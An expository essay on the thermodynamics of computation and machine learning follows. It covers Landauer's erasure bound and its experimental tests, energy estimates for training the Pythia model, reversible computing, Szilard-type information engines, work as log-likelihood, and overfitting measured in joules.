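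Experiments agree with the bound. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a one-bit memory consisting of a microscopic bead that can rest in either of two wells. As they erased it more slowly, the average heat released approached kT ln 2. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) confirmed the bound with wells created entirely by forces from a feedback system. According to *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), Orlov and colleagues moved charge through a resistor without erasing information and measured much less heat than kT ln 2.

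These results could have contradicted Landauer, so they are evidence that information theory and thermodynamics are linked in a memory. But they don't settle the dispute about machinery. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains that experimenters calculate the heat from the bead's path, which leaves out the far larger amount of energy the equipment uses.

### Fitting a straight line

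D'Ambrosia and colleagues applied the bound to one of the simplest learning problems, finding the slope of a line through the origin from noisy pairs (x, y). Their minimum is

energy = kT ln 2 × [H(data) − H(slope)]

with both entropies in bits. A normally distributed number in the standard 32-bit format has an entropy of about 26.5 bits. If the signal and the noise are equally strong, knowing x saves half a bit on y, so a pair has 52.4 bits. A million pairs then have 52.4 million bits, and erasing them takes at least 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules.

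The fitted slope hardly changes this minimum. If the true slope is 1 and the x values have the same spread as the noise, the slope's entropy is about 16 bits, which lowers the minimum by 4.5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Adding data increases the data's entropy and slightly reduces the slope's, because estimates from larger datasets agree more closely. D'Ambrosia and colleagues get nearly the same energy per example when they find the slope with SGD instead of the exact formula.

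Most of the minimum energy comes from digits that provide almost no information about the slope. The 24 bits of precision in each number account for over 90% of it. With the bfloat16 format, which is common in machine learning and has 8 bits of precision, the minimum for a million pairs falls to 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules.

The formula also depends on an accounting convention, in which the machine starts with blank memory, loads the data without using energy, computes the slope, erases everything else and passes the slope on. The convention leaves out any extra erasures along the way and assumes that no other copy of the data exists. But training data usually remain in storage, and a machine with access to the original can use it to reset its working copy reversibly, as described below. The 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules are therefore the energy needed to destroy the only copy of the data, which learning the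 slope doesn't require.

Under the same convention, making a prediction with the fitted line requires almost no energy, because dividing the prediction by the slope gives back the input. D'Ambrosia and colleagues expect models with many inputs to require more, because the inputs can't be recovered from the outputs alone.

### The distance to a real training run

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, estimate that training the Pythia language model with 1 billion weights took 7.3 × 10⁹ joules, about 2,000 kilowatt-hours. They calculated this figure, which covers only the processors, from 1.8 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and an assumed efficiency of 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. At that efficiency, each operation uses 4 × 10⁻¹² joules, or 1.4 billion times the Landauer bound of kT ln 2. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025)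 likewise puts modern computers about a billion times above the bound.

The gap between the energy the whole training run used and the minimum depends on which erasures are counted. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping only a 16-bit result erases about 16 bits. The training text had 300 billion tokens, each with at most 15.6 bits of information, since there were about 50,000 possible tokens.

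| What the calculation counts | Energy at 300 kelvin |
|---|---|
| Estimated use by the processors | 7.3 × 10⁹ J |
| 16 bits per operation, erased at Landauer's bound | about 80 J |
| Only the training text, erased at Landauer's bound | at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ J |
| No erasure | no positive minimum |

The estimated energy use is nearly 18 orders of magnitude above the minimum for erasing the text. Inefficient hardware accounts for about eight of these. The other ten arise because training produces and discards a vast number of intermediate results for each token. A tenfold error in the assumed efficiency would barely affect the comparison.

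### Computing without erasing

A computer that never erases anything avoids Landauer's bound. Charles Bennett proposed such a computer in 1973. It keeps a record of every step, copies the final answer into blank memory, and then runs all the steps backwards, which clears the record without erasing it. The copying uses an operation that flips a memory bit whenever the corresponding bit of the answer is 1. Repeating the operation undoes it, so it can also reset a working copy of data while the original exists. Reversible algorithms exist for linear regression and SGD.

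Reversible computing needs much more memory, and the heat it releases approaches zero only as its steps become very slow. *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) notes that any erasure in a finite time releases more than kT ln 2. In its report on the first bead experiment, Physics World called reversible computing possible but extremely challenging.

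Chen and Limmer (2026), in *Entropy Production Bounds the Accuracy of Computation in Markov Networks*, studied a different cost, that of following a changing input. In their model, a random network relaxes towards an equilibrium that the input keeps moving, so its output lags behind. Close to equilibrium they prove that

(lag error)² ≤ memory time × rate of entropy production

with entropy in units of k. The memory time measures how strongly and for how long the output fluctuates at equilibrium. If it is 0.1 seconds and the output lags by 10 percentage points, the network must produce at least 0.1k of entropy per second.

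Chen and Limmer's inequality rules out a large lag without dissipation. It doesn't quite support their conclusion that accurate computation requires either dissipation or long-lived memory, because it also implies that a network producing almost no entropy has almost no lag. But some tasks need a lag, and for these the inequality sets a minimum rate of dissipation. For example, when Chen and Limmer trained simulated networks to give outputs that depended on past inputs, the networks used their lag as a memory. The lag stayed below the inequality's limit in simulations of four biological systems, including a gene switch and an ion channel, each tested with 1,000 random inputs.

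### Bits learned per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi also ask how much a learner can find out about its environment for each joule. They start from an inequality that Sebastian Goldt and Udo Seifert published in 2017. If Q is the heat released and ΔS the change in the learner's own entropy,

bits gained about the data ≤ (ΔS + Q/T) / (k ln 2)

The learner can't gain more information about the environment than it gains about the data from that environment. If it works in repeated cycles and reuses its memory, the entropy change ΔS averages zero. It can then learn at most 1/(kT ln 2) bits per joule, or 3.5 × 10²⁰ at 300 kelvin.

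The limit disappears if someone else supplies blank memory. Suppose the environment is a string of n random bits and the learner receives n zeros. The learner can acquire all n bits using Bennett's copying operation, with arbitrarily little heat. But producing n blank bits from used ones takes at least n kT ln 2 of energy. Including that energy restores the limit, so the limit applies to reusing memory.

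Training any current model takes far more energy than this minimum. The Pythia model's weights hold 16 billion bits, at 16 bits per weight. Even if all of those bits were knowledge about the world, training would have yielded about 2 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi report 0.1 bits per joule by a different measure. They compare this model with a smaller one from the same family, count the bits the larger model saves in encoding a billion test tokens, and divide by the extra energy used to train it.

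That figure grows with the length of the test. On a trillion tokens, the same two models would score 100 bits per joule, and the bits saved would be more than the weights can store. The measure can rank training methods on a fixed test, as Takahashi and Hayashi intend, but dividing it by 3.5 × 10²⁰ would not show how close a model is to the thermodynamic limit.

### Letting thermal noise do the sampling

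A digital computer uses energy to suppress thermal noise, and more energy to generate random numbers when a learning method needs them. Thermodynamic computing uses the noise as its source of randomness. An engineer builds a circuit whose physical energy in joules, divided by kT, equals the energy function of a model such as a Boltzmann machine. At a fixed temperature, reading the circuit's state at intervals gives samples from the model.

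*Learning with springs and sticks* (Mantilla Calderón and Aspuru-Guzik, 2025) describes a mechanical version. Jointed sticks form a bent line, and a spring connects each data point to the line. A spring of stiffness κ stretched by δ stores energy ½κδ², so the springs' total energy is proportional to the squared error. Friction lets the sticks settle near the best fit, and heat keeps them moving around it.

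Suppose 20 springs, each with a stiffness κ of 10⁻⁶ newtons per metre, hold a single stick that can only move up and down. At 300 kelvin, the stick's height varies with a standard deviation of 14 nanometres. The same formula gives the uncertainty of a Bayesian who starts from a flat prior and estimates an average from 20 measurements, each with an error variance of kT/κ. The stick's height at any moment is therefore a sample from the Bayesian's posterior.

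The device exists only as a simulation on ordinary computers. On small problems it fitted data about as well as networks with 16 hidden neurons, but each pass through the data took longer to run. These results are evidence that the design can learn, but they don't show, even in simulation, that it would use less energy than a digital chip. A fair measurement on hardware would have to include the energy used in loading the data, reading out the states and waiting long enough between samples.

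In their simulations, Mantilla Calderón and Aspuru-Guzik also found what they call a thermodynamic learning barrier. As they made the springs weaker, the free energy that the system released levelled off at a minimum and its error rose sharply. They suggest that other learning systems have similar barriers. Weak springs predictably fit badly, since thermal motion swamps them. But the minimum also rose in proportion to friction, which is odd because the free energy difference between two given states can't depend on friction. The minimum may therefore partly reflect how they ran the simulations or estimated the free energy.

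### Whether thermodynamics limits the pace of AI

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and draws a gigawatt of power. At the efficiency that Takahashi and Hayashi assume, the run takes 4.6 days. If every operation erased 16 bits at exactly Landauer's bound, the run would take 5 milliseconds at the same power. The bound does not limit training at present, and engineers would have to halve the energy per operation about 26 times before it did.

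Physics World's report suggested that circuits might operate near the limit by 2035. Starting in 2026, the energy per multiplication would have to halve every four months to close the whole gap by then. A single switch is closer to the limit than a multiplication is, because a multiplication uses many switches and moves data between them.

Diminishing returns from larger training runs don't indicate a thermodynamic limit either. In the usual scaling laws, a model's loss falls as a power of the number of operations, so each further operation improves the model less. These laws don't include energy, and the same pattern would hold on a computer that used none. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute the diminishing returns to slow convergence of the algorithms and to engineering losses such as idle hardware, data movement and cooling.

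Energy can still slow AI down, because power stations take years to build and chips overheat. But those constraints depend on how much energy today's machines use, which better hardware can reduce by many orders of magnitude before Landauer's bound matters. An algorithm that needs fewer operations also saves energy on any hardware. The number of bits a model learns also doesn't determine how much it improves. For example, Lamb and colleagues found an 80-bit correction for a safety judge. Erasing 80 bits at Landauer's bound takes 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

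## Engines that earn energy by predicting

Erasing a bit releases heat, and Szilard's one-molecule box can do the reverse, using a known bit to turn heat into work. For engines of this kind, a model's log-likelihood multiplied by kT is an amount of work in joules.

### A box with one molecule

In Szilard's engine, someone who knows that the molecule is on the left lets it push the partition to the right-hand wall. This delivers kT ln 2 of work, the same as the minimum needed to erase a bit, and the energy comes from the surroundings as heat. *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines* (2025) describes such engines that researchers have built, at scales from nanometres to the macroscopic.

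Partial knowledge can also yield energy. *Adversarial Thermodynamics* (Arcos, Faist and colleagues, 2025) analyses a box in which a referee puts the molecule on the left with a known probability. Without looking, the operator slowly moves the partition until the left side fills a fraction q of the box. If the molecule is on the left, its space changes from half the box to a fraction q, and the operator gains kT ln(2q). If it is on the right, the operator gains kT ln(2(1 − q)), which is a loss when q is above ½ because the operator has to compress the molecule.

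Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time and "left" stands for heads. The share q is then the probability of heads in the operator's model. The table gives the work in units of kT.

| Model's probability of heads | Work if heads | Work if tails | Average per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| 99% | 0.683 | −3.912 | 0.224 |
| 99.9% | 0.692 | −6.215 | 0.001 |
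| 99.99% | 0.693 | −8.517 | −0.228 |
| 100% | 0.693 | unlimited loss | unlimited loss |

If p is the true distribution, the average work is

W = kT [D(p‖fair coin) − D(p‖model)]

The first term, 0.368 kT, is the most that anyone can earn on average from this coin. The second is the loss from a wrong model, which is 0.144 kT for the model that gives heads a 99% probability. The loss at 100% arises because, on tails, the operator would have to squeeze the molecule into zero volume.

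John Kelly found in 1956 that the same logarithms apply to a gambler who splits a stake between heads and tails at even odds. But wealth multiplies from bet to bet, while work adds up, and Arcos and colleagues show that this difference changes the best strategy for a cautious operator. The true probability is the best position only for an operator who wants the most work on average. At one moderate level of caution, the best position for the 90% coin is 75%, which reduces the average work by a fifth, to 0.30 kT, and halves the fluctuations.

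### Work as log-likelihood

*Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production* (Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu, 2021) extended this kind of result to any sequence of symbols. The data are stored in a row of physical systems, such as magnetic particles, whose states all have the same energy. An engine processes these systems one at a time. If there are M possible symbols and the model gives symbol y the probability p(y), the engine can work as follows.

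1. It suddenly raises the energy of each state y from zero to −kT ln p(y). For the symbol that is actually there, this takes −kT ln p(y) of work.
2. It slowly changes the energies until every state has the energy kT ln M. The sum Z is 1 both before and after, so the free energy −kT ln Z does not change and the average work is zero.
3. It suddenly lowers all the energies back to zero and gains kT ln M.

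The engine earns kT [ln p(y) + ln M] in total, which for a coin is kT ln 2p, as in the box. With a memory, its prediction for each symbol can depend on the symbols before it. The probabilities multiply and their logarithms add up, so for L symbols

W = kT [ln p(data | model) + L ln M]

The last term is the same for every engine, so the engine that earns the most from given data has the model with the highest likelihood. An engine earns kT ln 2 for every bit by which its model compresses the data. If heads and tails alternate perfectly but either may come first, an engine without memory earns nothing, because each symbol alone looks random. An engine that remembers the previous symbol earns kT ln 2 from every symbol after the first.

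For the eight tosses with seven heads, an engine with a weight of 7/8 earns 2.53 kT. An engine that predicts each toss from the earlier ones, as in the prequential code, earns 5.55 − 4.28 = 1.27 kT, where 4.28 is the Bayesian free energy in nats. So in at least one device, a Bayesian free energy corresponds to work. This holds because the engine uses the tosses as fuel, and the model's weights need no thermal energy of their own.

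The theorem assumes a perfectly efficient engine and includes only the energy the engine gets from the data. To choose the best engine, Boyd and colleagues give every candidate its own copy of the training data. Copying a binary string uses up one blank bit per symbol, and each blank bit could have yielded kT ln 2 of energy, the most an engine can extract per symbol. Training therefore cannot produce a net energy gain, and any gain has to come from later data.

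The theorem also doesn't show that any natural process selects the top-ranked engine. The 2021 paper ends with the question of whether the universe itself naturally learns, but a ranking of engines gives no reason to expect physical systems to move up it.

Work is also related to the code length needed to describe parameters. *Optimal Work Extraction and the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Touzo, Marsili and colleagues, 2020) studies boxes with many molecules and several compartments. In each cycle an operator prepares the gas, inserts walls, counts the molecules in each compartment and lets the walls move until the pressures are equal. The largest possible average work is kT times the minimax redundancy, which is the extra code length that the best general-purpose code needs, in the worst case, compared with a code chosen in hindsight. The redundancy is ln 2 for one molecule and two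 halves, as in Szilard's engine, and 2.28 for six molecules and three compartments. With very many molecules, the work is at most half of kT times the entropy of the count, so erasing the record of the count takes at least twice as much energy as the engine extracted.

### Overfitting in joules

An engine tuned to its training data can do much worse on new data. In the example of eight tosses, the coin's true probability of heads was 3/4, so an engine can earn at most 0.131 kT per toss on average. The engine with a weight of 7/8 on heads earns 0.316 kT per toss on the training data but only 0.073 kT on new tosses. The difference of 0.243 kT is the generalisation gap of 0.351 bits, converted into energy. If all eight tosses had been heads, which happens 10% of the time, the engine that earned the most on the training data would have had a weight of 1 on heads and lost an unlimited amount of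 energy on the first tail.

In *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization*, Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues (2024) calculated how this risk depends on an engine's memory. Their data came from a randomly generated source with five hidden states that emits zeros and ones. The engines had one, two or three memory states, and for each training sequence the researchers searched all possible designs for the one that earned the most energy. They then calculated how much energy that engine would earn in the long run on new data from the same source.

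For one training sequence, cut off at every length up to 100 symbols, engines with more memory always extracted more work during training. On new data, however, the three-state engine faced unlimited losses until the training sequence was about 50 symbols long. An engine with more memory states is more likely to have a state in which some symbol never appears during training, and it then gives that symbol a probability of zero in that state. After training on 100 symbols, the three-state engine earned nearly as much energy on new data as a perfect model of the source would.

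The researchers then added two costs to the training objective. One is for setting up the engine's probabilities, at −α kT ln p(y) for each symbol y in each memory state. If a memory state has met symbol y N(y) times, out of N symbols in all, training now maximises Σ [N(y) + α] ln p(y), and the solution is

p(y) = [N(y) + α] / (N + αM)

With α = 1 this is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives 0.8 for seven heads in eight tosses. An engine with that weight earns 0.123 kT per toss on new tosses, close to the maximum of 0.131 kT. The other loss occurs when an engine starts in a random memory state and predicts poorly until it synchronises with the source. This loss penalises engines whose memory states make very different predictions without good evidence for the differences.

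Boyd and colleagues compared training with neither cost, with each cost alone and with both, using 200 sequences for each of six lengths from 4 to 128. For engines with three memory states and sequences of 50 symbols, training without costs earned the most energy on the training data and the least on new data. Training with both costs did the reverse. With both costs, engines with more memory consistently did better, even for short sequences. These comparisons average e raised to the work (in units of kT), because a single infinite loss would make an ordinary average meaningless. An infinite loss counts as zero in this calculation, so the averages understate how badly the worst engines do.

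The paper concludes that the laws of physics help create the conditions for predictive intelligence. Physics determines the penalty for a wrong prediction, which is kT times a relative entropy, but the researchers chose much of what makes their engines generalise. They propose the energy required for set-up rather than deriving it for a particular machine, and they are free to choose α. At α = 100, the formula gives a 0.51 probability of heads after seven heads in eight tosses, so the engine would have learned almost nothing. The random starting state is also a choice, since an engine that always starts in the same state doesn't need the set-up energy. They also limit the memory, because an engine with enough memory could store the training sequence and earn kT ln 2 from every symbol.

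Laplace's rule follows from a uniform prior without thermodynamics, so the physics provides a new reason to use that prior. An experimenter could test that reason by building an engine, measuring the energy needed to set its probabilities, and checking whether α is near 1.

### The cost of useless memory

*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) starts from a system that merely responds to a changing signal. For example, a molecule in a cell may change shape with the concentration of a nutrient. The system's energy E(s, x) depends on its state s and the signal x. At each step, the signal jumps to a new value x′ while s stays the same, and then the system relaxes.

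The jump does an amount of work E(s, x′) − E(s, x) on the system. The system's free energy, averaged over signals, is the average of E minus kT H(s|x), with the entropy in nats. The dissipated work is the work done minus the rise in free energy. The energy terms cancel, which leaves

dissipated work = kT [H(s|x′) − H(s|x)] = kT [I(s;x) − I(s;x′)]

The last step holds because s has not changed. I(s;x) is the information the system holds about the current signal, and I(s;x′) is the part of that information that helps predict the next one. Still and colleagues call the difference, I(s;x) − I(s;x′), "useless nostalgia". Relaxation can only add to the dissipation, so the work dissipated over a whole run is at least kT times the sum of these differences.

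Suppose a light has a 10% chance of switching between on and off each second. A system that copies the light's state every second stores 1 bit, of which 0.53 bits help to predict the next state. Because the other 0.47 bits don't help, the system must dissipate at least 0.33 kT per second. If the chance of switching were 50%, this minimum would be kT ln 2, and if the light switched every second, it would be zero.

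The actual dissipation can be much larger than the minimum. For the copy to be wrong only once in a thousand times, the wrong state must have 6.9 kT more energy than the right one. Every time the light changes, the system is in the wrong state and releases about that much heat as it relaxes. This comes to 0.69 kT per second with the 90% light, about twice the minimum, and 6.9 kT per second with the alternating light, even though the memory then predicts the next state almost perfectly. A predictive memory is therefore necessary for high efficiency but not sufficient.

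A stone that ignores the light also meets the bound, without remembering or predicting anything. The difference between the two kinds of information is the information bottleneck's objective with β = 1, where keeping nothing does as well as keeping the best record. Still and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to systems that must keep some memory to function. They also assume that the system doesn't influence the signal, which excludes an animal that acts on its surroundings. "Useless" refers only to the next step, so information that would help two steps later still counts as waste.

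*The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (Garner, 2021) similarly found that machines that generate a pattern piece by piece need extra work, in proportion to how much information their memory discards about the pattern's past that had no bearing on its future. A suitable design can reduce this extra work to zero. *On the Thermodynamics of Prediction under Dissipative Adaptation* (Ueltzhöffer, 2020) suggests why nature might favour predictive systems: a structure sustained by a small energy difference must be efficient to persist. The paper doesn't test this argument with simulations, and the argument needs more than efficiency, as the example of the stone shows.

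### How efficiently a physical neuron learns

In *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning* (2016), Goldt and Seifert apply thermodynamics to the weights themselves. They model a neuron whose weights are physical quantities that fluctuate in a heat bath while each label pulls them in one direction. They prove that the information the neuron's outputs carry about the labels cannot exceed the entropy the weights produce, an inequality of the same kind as the one Takahashi and Hayashi start from. They define the learning efficiency as this information divided by this entropy.

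For one weight and one label, a strong pull releases 8 kT of heat if it starts suddenly and 0.16 kT if it builds up over 100 times the weight's relaxation time. The slower pull raises the calculated efficiency from about 6.5% to 66%.

The labels in that model are random, so the neuron can only memorise them. In *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks*, Goldt and Seifert (2017) studied a student that learns from a teacher and has to label new inputs. The information that the student's answer gives about the correct label of a new input cannot exceed the entropy production per weight. This bound is too loose to be useful for large networks, because each example pulls the weights in a different direction and the heat grows without limit. Goldt and Seifert therefore derived a tighter bound that leaves out the heat needed to maintain a steady state. Three classic learning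 rules each reached a maximum efficiency of about 20% relative to this bound. The share of the total energy that goes into learning would be much smaller, close to zero in a large network of this kind.

### Whether true beliefs take work

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argued that forming accurate beliefs is work in the thermodynamic sense. Someone who knew the position and velocity of every molecule in a glass of warm water could extract electricity from it and leave ice behind. If a mind could acquire such knowledge without interacting with the water or doing work, it could break the second law. Accurate beliefs therefore require evidence.

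For example, suppose the molecule in the one-molecule box is equally likely to be on either side, but the operator is 90% confident, without evidence, that it is on the left. The operator then loses an average of 0.51 kT per cycle. No level of confidence held without evidence produces an average gain.

The claim about work is too strong, because Bennett's copying operation can record a random bit in blank memory with arbitrarily little work. Yudkowsky knew that others assign the work to erasing the memory for the next observation, and called the distinction a matter of words and perspective. The two accounts do give the same total over a complete cycle, but the distinction matters for a learner that has spare memory or keeps what it has learned. The bound of Still and colleagues is consistent with this, since dissipation arises when the signal changes and a memory no longer matches it.

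The argument also concerns mutual information, which a belief can carry even when it is false. An operator who always gets the molecule's side wrong has a full bit of information about it, and getting that bit takes as much energy as getting a correct belief. The operator will still lose energy without limit by acting on the belief. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making a memory depend on the world, but not for interpreting the memory correctly.

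### Why a computer's training loss is not its energy use

In these engines, the data are the fuel and the model's probabilities are the machine's energy levels. A digital computer stores both as numbers, so the energy it uses barely depends on how accurate the model is. Multiplying by 0.99 takes about as much energy as multiplying by 0.9, whichever probability is more accurate, and a training step on random labels uses about as much as one on correct labels. Garner distinguishes between limits that follow from information alone and losses that depend on the hardware, such as resistance in transistors. The hardware losses account for nearly all the energy a computer uses.

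The energy such an engine could deliver is also far smaller than the energy used in training. A perfect engine whose model had a loss of 2 nats per token would deliver about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ joules from Pythia's training text, and would destroy the text in the process. Lowering the loss from 3 nats to 2 would account for 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ joules of that. The training run used about 7 × 10⁹ joules. A lower loss also means that the engine delivers more energy, but developers typically get a lower loss by training for longer, which uses more energy.
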